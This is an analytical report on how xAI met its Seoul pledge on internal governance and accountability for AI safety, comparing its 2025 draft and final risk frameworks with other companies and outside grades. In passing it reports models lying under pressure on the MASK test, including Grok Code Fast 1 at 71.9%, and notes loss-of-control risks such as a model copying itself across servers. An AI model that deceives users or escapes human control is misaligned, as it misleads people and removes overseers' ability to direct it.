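# xAI's Seoul pledge on internal governance and accountability for its safety framework

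## What xAI promised in Seoul in May 2024

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023, and its main product is Grok, a chatbot that also runs inside the social network X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on February 2, 2026, and Quartz now describes it as SpaceX's AI division. The company took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, but it made its Seoul pledge as xAI.

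That pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, eight voluntary promises about severe risks from the most capable AI models. Companies most often have in mind the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea secured the promises and announced them on May 21, 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories: nine American companies (xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Inflection AI), Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined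 later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows names added in February 2025.

Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it will assess and limit severe risks, by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025.

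The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups the promises under three outcomes. Outcome 1 is that companies identify, assess and manage risks, and it covers the first five commitments:

- I: assess the risks of frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
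- II: set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close each model comes to them.
- III: explain how the company will choose and apply measures that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).
- IV: lay down what happens when a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it at all.
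- V: keep investing in the ability to do all of this.

Outcome 2 is that companies are accountable for developing and deploying models safely. It contains only the sixth commitment. Outcome 3 is transparency towards outsiders, and it contains the last two commitments.

### Commitment VI, phrase by phrase

Commitment VI is a single sentence that requires companies to "adhere to the commitments outlined in I-V". It introduces the governance requirements with the words "including by", which makes governance a means of keeping the other five promises. A company would therefore break Commitment VI if it released a model that exceeded its own threshold, however good its governance structure was. It would also fall short if it stayed within its thresholds thanks to a few careful engineers but lacked the structure it had promised.

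In Commitment VI, companies promised to develop and continuously review "internal accountability and governance frameworks". These are internal arrangements for who may approve a release, who checks that decision, and who answers for it if it goes wrong. They are distinct from the safety framework, which is the public document due by the Paris summit. Companies usually describe some of these arrangements in their safety frameworks, but an internal handbook could satisfy Commitment VI taken alone.

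The last promise is to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". "To do so" refers to adhering to commitments I-V, so resources are sufficient if they are enough to carry those out. The amount needed can grow, because a company that trains larger models and releases them more often has more to assess. A safety team that was big enough in 2024 may be too small two years later.

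Five questions follow from these phrases.

| Question | Evidence an outsider could have |
|---|---|
| Does a governance framework exist? | A published account of who decides, who oversees the decision and what follows a breach |
| Is it kept under review? | Dated versions, change notes with reasons, a review schedule, admissions of past lapses |
| Are roles and responsibilities assigned? | Posts or people by name, their duties, the person or body they report to |
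| Are resources sufficient? | Head count, budget or computing time for safety work; departures and vacancies; late or missing assessments |
| Are I-V followed? | Test results for each model, outside reviews, incident reports, accounts from staff |

The easiest test to pass is whether a framework has an accountability element at all. METR found one in all twelve of the safety policies it compared in December 2025, including xAI's. But METR's category covers "intentions to implement" oversight, so a company can qualify with only a plan. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets a slightly higher bar. It recommends that a framework specify the internal and external oversight mechanisms, but qualifies this advice with "to the extent feasible" and "as appropriate".

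Reviews of safety frameworks are better documented. Anthropic, another of the sixteen signatories, published nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, the latest being the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In its notes on the October 2024 version, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Small admissions like these are good evidence that someone at Anthropic compared its practice with the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* instead committed the company to an assessment at least every twelve months and to publishing material changes, with their justification, within 30 days.

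Still, a new version shows only that a company revised its rules, and it may have loosened them. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, keeping a set of plans for itself and moving its more ambitious measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to follow alone. The Seoul text permits such changes if the company publicly explains its reasons, as Anthropic did.

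It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether resources are sufficient, and they mostly have to infer it. Anthropic makes one officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", so employees at least know whom to complain to, but its policy gives no figure. A missed deadline or a model released without an assessment can show that resources fell short (or that management had other priorities), but hardly anything an outsider can see would show that they were enough. Resignations are weaker evidence than they seem, since people leave for many reasons and a company can replace them.

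A company's documents alone cannot show whether it follows Commitments I-V. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the published texts, acknowledges that its method cannot show whether practice matches them. It also documents much discretionary language and many deferred commitments. If a company writes only that it "may" run a test, it can skip the test without breaking its word. The study allows that such looseness may suit a framework meant to help a company learn while the science is young, and it leaves open whether frameworks should serve that purpose or give outsiders something to verify. Commitment VI appears under the heading of accountability, so the second purpose seems hard to avoid there.

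### What the promise leaves open

Commitment VI does not require a particular post, a board committee, an auditor or a minimum number of staff. A chief executive could take on every role personally and still comply with its wording. The pledge also carries no penalty. It applies only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company whose best model trailed the leaders could claim that the promises did not yet bind it.

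There is a reasonable case for this looseness, because the signatories ranged from start-ups to Amazon and Samsung, and one governance structure would not have suited them all. In the UK government announcement, Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, praised the commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change". Fewer companies might also have signed a stricter text, particularly in China and the United Arab Emirates.

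Each company judges its own compliance with the Seoul commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the accountability of voluntary commitments by AI laboratories, including Seoul's, as failing because companies report on themselves and nobody outside verifies the reports. It gives the example of OpenAI, which in mid-2024 dissolved its superalignment team, a group working on the control of future AI systems. Senior safety researchers left, and no accountability mechanism took effect. An internal auditor might have helped. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) relays an argument by the governance researcher Schuett that pausing development costs so much that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially, and that they therefore need an audit function to check them against their own commitments. Commitment VI does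 not require companies to have an audit function.

xAI's corporate form gave no extra assurance. The company began as a public-benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but according to Quartz it had dropped that status by May 2024, the month of the pledge.

Earlier promises gave some reason to doubt the Seoul commitments even at the time. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly, which recounts this in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The *International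 AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, with the poorest record on securing model weights.

Some signatories also missed the Seoul deadline. Ten months after the Paris summit, METR's list of published policies still lacked six of the sixteen original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. xAI had at least produced a draft in February 2025, which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, later assessed in its Seoul Tracker.

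Some supporters of the pledge also expected regulation. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher and Turing Award winner, welcomed the pledge in the UK government announcement but added that regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, speaking as safety adviser to xAI, said in the same announcement that the commitments would help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice later set firmer requirements.

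### How much a company's silence proves

Commitment VII matters because much of the evidence in the table exists only if a company publishes it. Signatories promised public transparency on how they implement Commitments I-VI, which covers their governance arrangements. They may withhold information whose release would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It is unclear whether that last condition limits both exceptions or only the commercial one. If it limits only the commercial one, any increase in risk, however small, would justify withholding information. On either reading, the company judges for itself whether an exception applies, and the AGORA text does not require it to announce that it has withheld something.

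The exceptions justify withholding some details much more than others. An attacker or competitor would gain little from knowing the title of the person in charge of a safety framework, or that the board receives safety reports. Other signatories publish both, and a company that discloses neither has probably fallen short of Commitment VII. Budgets and team sizes are closer to commercial secrets, so withholding them is much weaker evidence of falling short. Withholding any of these details doesn't show whether a company has met Commitment VI, because it may have assigned every role without disclosing it.

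Companies should still give "trusted actors" the information they withhold from the public. These actors include the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, which for xAI is the United States. The public would not necessarily learn whether a company had shared the information.

Commitment VIII is even weaker. Companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the companies' risks, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. A company could satisfy this commitment by stating that no outsider takes part.

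### What a specific answer looks like

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, shows that a company can describe internal roles in detail without revealing anything sensitive. Under the policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, interprets its wording and handles reports of possible breaches. Staff experts draft a risk report on the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer approve it, then send it with their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board.

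The two executives cannot decide alone if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. In that case, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

An employee who suspects a breach can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company must investigate promptly, record its findings, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board on these reports every quarter. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may also tell the public.

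Even this answer has gaps. Anthropic's policy names the post but not the person who holds it. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review does not assess whether the resulting decisions were sound.

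## The February 2025 draft and the Seoul Tracker's verdict

xAI's first public answer to the Seoul pledge was much less specific. On February 10, 2025, the day of the deadline, xAI published an eight-page draft of its Risk Management Framework (RMF). Most of it concerns tests that could show whether Grok gives dangerous help with weapons or lies under pressure. The governance provisions fill little more than a page near the end, in a part on "operational and societal risks" that also covers truth-seeking tools and an ID system for AI agents.

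### Risk owners, complaints and emergencies

xAI's main idea for internal accountability was the risk owner, a person responsible for reducing one kind of risk before it does harm. The company wrote that it intended to designate such people. As an example, it suggested one owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control (the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system).

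The plan to appoint risk owners is the part of the draft closest to the "roles" and "responsibilities" in Commitment VI, and dividing the work by type of risk makes sense. But xAI only stated an intention to appoint people and named nobody. It also did not say whether a risk owner could delay a release or whom a risk owner would report to. The draft does not mention staff, budgets or computing time for safety work, so it does not address the "sufficient resources" in Commitment VI.

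The passage on releases has the same gap. xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate "only if" Grok's test scores stayed within stated thresholds, but then allowed that the benefits of a particular release might outweigh the risks on a particular test. Its example was a model that poses a high risk of some cyberattacks but helps defenders more than attackers. The exception is reasonable, but the draft does not assign anyone to decide when it applies, and it mentions neither the board nor the chief executive.

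xAI was firmest about complaints from staff. It wrote that it "will allow" employees to report noncompliance anonymously, with protection from retaliation, whereas most of its other governance provisions hang on "intend", "may" or "would". It did not specify who would receive the reports or what the recipient would have to do with them.

The same passage includes regular reviews of xAI's own compliance in a list of matters on which the company "may publish" information. This most likely means that xAI planned to conduct the reviews but might keep the results private. The list also includes the share of xAI's code that Grok writes and surveys of employees about where AI is heading. Outsiders could have learned a good deal from either if xAI had committed to publishing them.

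For emergencies, xAI described what it "would" do if it learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, and introduced the steps with "including potentially":

- notify law enforcement agencies immediately and cooperate with them;
- cut off the user accounts involved, if someone was using xAI's systems in the event;
- shut the system down completely for a time, if leaving it on would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe;
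- carry out a post-mortem afterwards and use it to change xAI's risk management.

Before a shutdown, somebody would have to judge, perhaps within hours, whether an increase in risk was unjustifiable, and xAI did not assign that decision either. The post-mortem is the best of the four steps. xAI meant it to cover systemic causes, such as a poor safety culture, as well as the immediate fault. That is close to the continuous review in Commitment VI, although it would begin only after something had gone badly wrong.

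### Future models and missing thresholds

The draft did not apply to any Grok model that people could use at the time. xAI expected the RMF to cover "future models not currently in development", which excluded both released models and those it was already building. xAI could therefore have launched a new model months later without the draft applying to it. Commitment I does not have this gap because it also covers training.

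The draft also set no thresholds. It used a placeholder letter and an example for each one, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test in their own specialities, and the best language models had reached 35.4% by January 2025.

The example figures were quite strict. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, xAI suggested a limit of 65%, below the 82.2% that OpenAI's older model GPT-4 had scored. A capable model could stay under such a limit only if its safeguards kept it from giving the right answers. But xAI put off choosing the actual tests and limits for malicious use to a later version, and it acknowledged that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, describes the draft as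 largely placeholders. The missing limits also weakened the governance provisions, because risk owners had nothing definite to enforce.

On February 20, xAI issued a second version. Its governance provisions match the first version's word for word. The only substantive change is a new exception that lets Grok answer otherwise restricted requests if the information is already easy to find, for instance through an internet search. The exception is defensible, since refusing to repeat what a search engine returns protects few people. But xAI gave no reason for it and listed no changes, so readers would have had to compare the two texts to notice that the rule had loosened. The second version is still labeled "first draft iteration".

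In March 2025, METR compared this second version with eleven other companies' policies and found that it contained five of METR's nine common elements. Accountability was not among the five, and only xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia lacked that element. METR also did not list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting the deployment or development of a model.

METR did not explain its judgment on accountability. The judgment looks a little harsh given that xAI had proposed risk owners and anonymous reporting, but METR's category covers oversight of how a company carries out its policy, and xAI had not proposed anyone to check on the risk owners. METR also cautioned that some companies may deal with accountability in separate policies.

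Other companies in the comparison had disclosed more about who decides. Cohere's chief executive had given the company's chief scientist the final say on whether a product is safe enough. G42 had set up a governance board of four officers, including its general counsel, to review its most capable models and investigate reports of noncompliance. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, planned to have a staff member report to its board every quarter on how the company was carrying out its policy. xAI could probably have published such an arrangement too, since a company of Magic's size had done so.

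### What the Seoul Tracker measured

The best-known verdict on the draft came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that started in early 2024, is funded by donations and relies largely on volunteers for its campaigns. Its Seoul Tracker gives each of the sixteen original signatories a letter grade.

On February 19, 2025, the Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen companies, including xAI, Meta and Mistral AI, had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the Seoul commitment. By implication, the other six had met every component, but the highest grade was only a B-, which went to Anthropic, so the Midas Project evidently graded the quality of the policies as well as their existence. Six companies received an F. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

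The announcement does not give xAI's grade. It was probably not an F, because the tracker gave six Fs, the same as the number of original signatories missing from METR's list of published policies. The matching counts are only suggestive, since METR noted that two of the missing companies, IBM and Samsung, had published similar documents. The announcement came a day before the second version of xAI's framework, so it can only have reflected the first.

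The tracker may not have assessed Commitment VI. On its home page, The Midas Project refers to "five key components" and describes the pledge as a promise to adopt "red line" risk evaluation policies, which set limits a company will not cross. The pledge's first outcome also has five commitments, so the components may be Commitments I-V. Neither the home page nor the announcement lists the components or mentions assigned roles or resources for safety work.

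xAI's failure is therefore good evidence that its draft fell short somewhere on assessing or limiting risk, which the missing thresholds alone would explain. It is weak evidence on governance. There is an indirect link, because a company that has set no thresholds has not met Commitment II and so falls short of Commitment VI too. But xAI could have failed a component in this way with an excellent internal structure, or with none at all.

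Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, advised readers not to take the grades too seriously. He presented the tracker as one opinionated view of the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. He also asked for corrections. But he was disappointed by what he found, and thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

His caution is sensible. The announcement does not explain how the five components determine a letter grade, and the Midas Project is not neutral, since it campaigns for stricter safety practices. The finding that xAI missed at least one component is more useful than any letter grade because readers can check it against the draft.

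### The deadline of May 10, 2025

In both versions of the draft, xAI planned to release an update within three months. That period ended on May 10, 2025 for the first version and May 20 for the second. xAI did not release an update by either date.

The Midas Project pointed out the lapse soon after May 10. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported it on May 14 and included no reply from xAI. The article wrongly places the draft's release at "the AI Seoul Summit in February"; the February summit was in Paris. Çelebi also cited a study in which SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, had found xAI's practices "very weak".

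xAI had written "we plan to", and a plan is less than a promise. Still, the company chose the date itself, and the finished framework was something it already owed under the Seoul pledge. The plan had also earned it some credit: METR listed xAI among the companies with a policy for updating their frameworks, and the passage it quoted as evidence was the three-month plan.

The final RMF is dated August 20, 102 days after May 10 (xAI, 2025). Gallagher counts it as six months late, which is correct only if the count starts at the Seoul deadline in February and the draft did not satisfy that deadline. There is a good case that it did not, since the draft set no thresholds and covered no existing model.

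During the delay, xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that the company had published no system card, the report on tests and risks that leading developers usually issue with a new model. xAI did not answer when Nolan's magazine, Fortune, asked whether one existed or would follow.

Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote on X that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't give details of the results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

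xAI was more open about faults that users could see for themselves. When they noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving an opinion, the company explained the cause, changed the model's instructions and published the details.

It is unclear whether releasing Grok 4 broke xAI's own rules. In the draft, xAI planned to share test results with "relevant audiences" at each major release, but those audiences did not have to include the public. If xAI was already developing Grok 4 in February, the draft did not cover it.

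## The August 2025 framework: risk owners, oversight and reporting

In the final RMF, issued on August 20, 2025, xAI settled which models its rules covered. It dropped the draft's sentence limiting them to models not yet in development and referred instead to "AI models such as Grok". The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, presents the company's work against severe harms as following the RMF. Grok 4 had been available since July, so xAI was now applying its framework to a model already in use.

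xAI also set two numerical limits for releases, where the draft had only placeholders. One concerns a test of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity group. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. The other limit concerns MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. In one MASK question, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model's answer differs from the one it gives to a neutral question, the answer counts as a lie. xAI requires a rate of lying below 1 in 2.

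Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI company safety watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that the MASK limit is very loose. Evasions and refusals do not count as lies, so a model can stay under the limit while rarely giving an honest answer. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%. Still, even a loose limit gives outsiders something to check a release against, which the draft did not.

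xAI set no limit for cyberattacks. It relied on training Grok to refuse clearly criminal requests, and on outside tests in which its models had performed below the level of a human professional.

### Roles

xAI's whole provision on roles is one sentence, in which it writes that "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners", including by making them responsible for reducing identified risks. In February it had only intended to designate such people. The present tense suggests that it had begun, but the wording is oddly indirect for a company that has made appointments. It would suit a company with several risk owners at work, and also one that had adopted the idea and appointed nobody yet.

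The August framework omits the draft's three example areas (weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control). xAI may have divided the work differently by then, but it could have listed the new areas. The draft's examples at least allowed a reader to ask xAI who was responsible for cyber risk. Readers of the final text cannot tell how many risk owners there are or what each one covers. xAI gives no names or job titles, and does not say whom a risk owner reports to or whether one can delay a release.

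The framework also doesn't mention staff, budgets or computing time. Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI had "only a few safety staff", too few to do safety research or put more than simple safeguards in place. If he was right, xAI was not providing the "sufficient resources" that Commitment VI calls for. But he gave no head count or source, so this is only an informed outsider's opinion.

### Oversight

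In the RMF, xAI mentions no role for its board, no safety committee, no auditor and no official who approves releases. It plans to review the framework continuously and check its own compliance regularly, which matches part of Commitment VI. But xAI does not specify who carries out the checks, how often they happen or who receives the results, so a risk owner could be reviewing their own work.

Outsiders appear in the framework mostly as advisers. SecureBio, the US standards agency NIST, the think tank RAND and the research consortium EBRC helped xAI identify which steps in making a biological or chemical weapon Grok should not help with. Their expertise is useful, but providing it gives them no say over whether xAI follows its own rules.

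xAI also withdrew a promise of outside testing. In xAI's February draft, the company had written that it "will subject" Grok's safeguards to attack by internal and external red teams, people who look for weaknesses by trying to break a system. The August text contains no such commitment. It allows only that xAI "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of what it publishes. xAI also dropped a promise to announce material changes to its tests and limits within a reasonable period, and kept a general intention to publish updates.

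A change to the Grok 4 model card shows why that second promise mattered. Stein-Perlman noticed that on August 21 or 22 xAI removed the card's references to testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to one deleted passage, Grok 4 without safeguards could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much as other leading models could. xAI did not announce the change, and the card was still dated August 20. The institute may have asked xAI not to name it. But xAI kept its claim that third-party testing had found Grok 4 weaker than a human professional at cyberattacks, and the card no longer identified who had done the testing.

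The framework is weakest on decisions to release a model. xAI deleted the draft's rule that safeguards are adequate "only if" test results stay within the stated thresholds. It wrote instead that it will "balance various factors" and that the need for certain safeguards "may depend" on test results. It kept the exception under which the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular test identifies.

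xAI's example of the exception, a model that helps cyber defenders more than attackers, became stricter. In February xAI wrote that such a model might be "beneficial to release overall". In August it gave the example of releasing the model to "certain trusted parties". But the exception is not limited to trusted parties, so xAI could still invoke it for a public release.

The RMF therefore sets two limits and permits xAI to exceed them, but gives no rule for deciding when to do so. xAI has good reason to weigh benefits against a test result, because a single test can be a poor guide to danger. But it identifies whoever does the weighing only as "we", which could mean Musk, a product manager or a risk owner. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Stein-Perlman quotes, objected that xAI lists no procedure for these decisions and no points at which anyone could veto one.

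Exceptions for individual customers have the same problem. xAI may let Grok answer dangerous requests from users it has vetted and trusts. The draft's example of such a user was an outside safety auditor, and in August xAI added "large enterprise customers under contract". Some large customers, such as vaccine makers, would have legitimate uses for such answers. But xAI earns money from these contracts, and the RMF does not bar the people who sell them from also deciding which customers to trust.

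### Reporting

xAI kept its firmest promise from the draft: it "will allow" employees to report departures from the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. It still does not specify who receives the reports or what the recipient must do. Both versions also state that employees have whistleblower protections if they take concerns to government agencies, but only about "imminent threats to public safety". An employee who thought xAI had skipped a required test would have the internal channel and, as far as the RMF goes, no protected route outside the company.

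As in the draft, public reporting is optional, and xAI "may publish" reviews of its adherence to the framework. In late summer it disclosed more test results than the framework required, publishing model cards for three models within about a month.

xAI loosened its plans for emergencies the most. The table compares what it wrote about an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event.

| Step | February draft | August RMF |
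|---|---|---|
| Acting to stop the event | xAI "would" take steps | xAI "may" take steps |
| Law enforcement | Would notify and cooperate immediately | May notify and cooperate, if xAI decides it is warranted |
| Users involved | Would act to isolate and revoke their accounts | May do so |
| The AI system | Would shut it down fully for a time if running it would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe | May do so, on the same condition |
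| Afterwards | Would hold a post-mortem and use it to change practices | May hold one, and may use it |

The change to the shutdown provision is hard to defend, even though the draft already had the hedge "including potentially". The provision applies only once xAI has judged the added risk unjustifiable, and by writing "may", xAI leaves itself free to keep running the system anyway.

Legal caution probably explains some of this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, but argue that frameworks exist partly to create that kind of accountability. They list the change from "would" to "may" and the dropped promise of external testing among revisions that companies made without clear justification. They also caution that a company can weaken its public wording while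 maintaining or improving its internal practice. A change log with reasons would have helped outsiders judge the revisions, and the Seoul text calls for companies to explain such changes.

### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI broke one of its two limits within about a week. It released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, and reported in the model card that it had lied in 71.9% of cases on MASK. In the RMF, xAI had made it a condition of release that a model keep to "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on that test.

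Stein-Perlman spotted the discrepancy. Then, in the week California's governor signed SB 53, Rocket Drew reported in The Information that xAI had violated its policy "according to company documents". Stein-Perlman told the publication that xAI was "trying to do so quietly". That is a little unfair, because xAI had itself published the figure. But it had not directly acknowledged that the figure was over its limit, as Stein-Perlman wrote in his own account.

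xAI's defense is in the card it issued with the model. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives the model's weaker dual-use capabilities (skills that serve both harmless and harmful ends) as a reason for rating the overall risk low. xAI also argued that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". Yet it acknowledged in the same card that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the Grok 4 tests on it.

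The argument about capabilities is partly convincing. A weaker model can do less damage if it lies, and MASK measures something only distantly related to a model escaping human control. Stein-Perlman himself thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk of that kind. The argument about coding is less convincing. A coding agent carries out many steps on a computer without a person approving each one, and one of the RMF's own examples of what an out-of-control model might do is copy itself across servers.

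xAI could also argue that the exception for expected benefits applied. But it justified the release by saying the risk was low, and did not explain which benefits outweighed the failed test. On a plain reading, the release broke the criterion, though xAI had left itself enough room to argue otherwise. For Commitment VI, it matters more that nobody outside xAI can tell who made the decision. If xAI had a risk owner for loss of control, that person should have reviewed this release, and the card should have recorded their conclusion.

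xAI's next release, Grok 4 Fast in September, exposed another gap in the RMF, which had not specified whether the dishonesty limit applies with reasoning on or off. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, an entry in its catalog of AI models, gives a dishonesty rate of 0.47 when the model reasons before answering and 0.63 when it does not, so the model met the limit only when it reasoned first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) again rates the overall risk as low.

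### Scores from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute

Two outside assessments in 2025 covered the August framework. In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked down discretionary wording. xAI scored 16% overall. The median was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest score, 34%.

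xAI also scored 16% for risk governance, eighth of the twelve companies and below the median of 20%. (The study's discussion gives 19%, and different figures for several other companies, but xAI is below the median either way.) The scores on individual criteria are more informative.

| Criterion | xAI | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | 25% | 75% (Microsoft) |
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 10% | 75% (six companies) |
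| Risk reports to senior management and the board | 0% | 75% (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Internal audit | 10% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 10% | 90% (G42) |
| Public account of the governance structure | 10% | 90% (Microsoft) |
| Procedures for escalating an emergency | 50% | 75% (Nvidia) |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 75% | 90% (Anthropic) |

xAI's low score for release decisions stands out because nine of the twelve companies reached at least 50%, and only Cohere scored as low as xAI. Internal audit was rare across the industry, so xAI's 10% there is close to normal. Some of the scores look generous. xAI received 50% for risk culture largely because it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and such a survey would not have to ask about risk. G42's 90% also calls for some caution, because SaferAI helped the company write its framework.

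The other assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the winter edition, a panel of eight experts graded eight companies on evidence collected up to November 8. xAI received a D for governance and accountability, with a score of 1.20 where an A is 4.0. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai also received a D, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

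That grade covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. The panel had evidence that xAI had still claimed in court to be a benefit corporation a year after giving up that status. xAI also had no public whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute rated the quality of its whistleblowing arrangements at 1.0 out of 10, compared with 4.7 to 4.9 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

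The panel judged the RMF in a separate category, safety frameworks, and gave xAI a D+. The institute's evidence sheet records no oversight body, no internal or external audit and no defined process for deployment decisions. The report recommends that xAI assign responsibilities and define procedures for acting on signs of risk. These findings closely match SaferAI's, but the two assessments are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and left only the grading to its panel.

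The two assessments differ on whistleblowing, where SaferAI gave xAI one of its best scores. Much of the gap arises because SaferAI rewarded the promise of anonymity and protection, while the institute also looked for confidentiality rules, deadlines for investigations and a right of appeal. But the institute made at least one questionable decision, giving xAI zero for explicitly protecting employees who report breaches of a safety framework, even though xAI promises exactly this in the RMF. A low overall score was still reasonable, since a promise of protection is worth much less to an employee who does not know who will read the complaint.

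xAI also answered the institute's survey, as four of the other seven companies did. In its answers, it described a designated role for overseeing whistleblowing, independent investigations and several reporting channels. The institute could not verify companies' claims, but if xAI's were accurate, the company had assigned at least one accountability role that it left out of the RMF.

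## New laws, new frameworks and the loss of safety staff, December 2025 to December 2026

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Before then, no regulator could penalize xAI simply for ignoring its own framework. The framework must also describe how the company sets up internal governance practices to ensure it follows its own procedures. Like Commitment VI, SB 53 does not prescribe a particular governance structure.

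The law is more specific about staff who raise concerns. A large developer must offer an anonymous internal channel to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It must not retaliate against them and must share their reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and justify the change.

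The EU Code of Practice goes further on governance. The Code is voluntary, and xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter. Under that chapter, a company must define responsibilities at every level and distinguish the jobs of managing risks, monitoring that work and assuring the board that it is adequate. Management must also ensure that the people in these jobs have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This closely matches the "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" of Commitment VI, except that the Code specifies the resources.

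### Two frameworks in six months

xAI (2025) issued the first version of its Frontier AI Framework (FAIF) on December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect, and declared near the top that it complied with the law. Much of the text came from the August RMF, including the two numerical limits and the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh a bad test result.

xAI's main addition on governance was to make risk owners responsible for "periodic audits to enforce framework implementation". This finally identified who checks whether the company follows its rules, but they are the same people who manage the risks. A risk owner who skipped a test would be auditing their own omission. xAI could have reduced this problem by having risk owners audit one another, but it did not say that they would.

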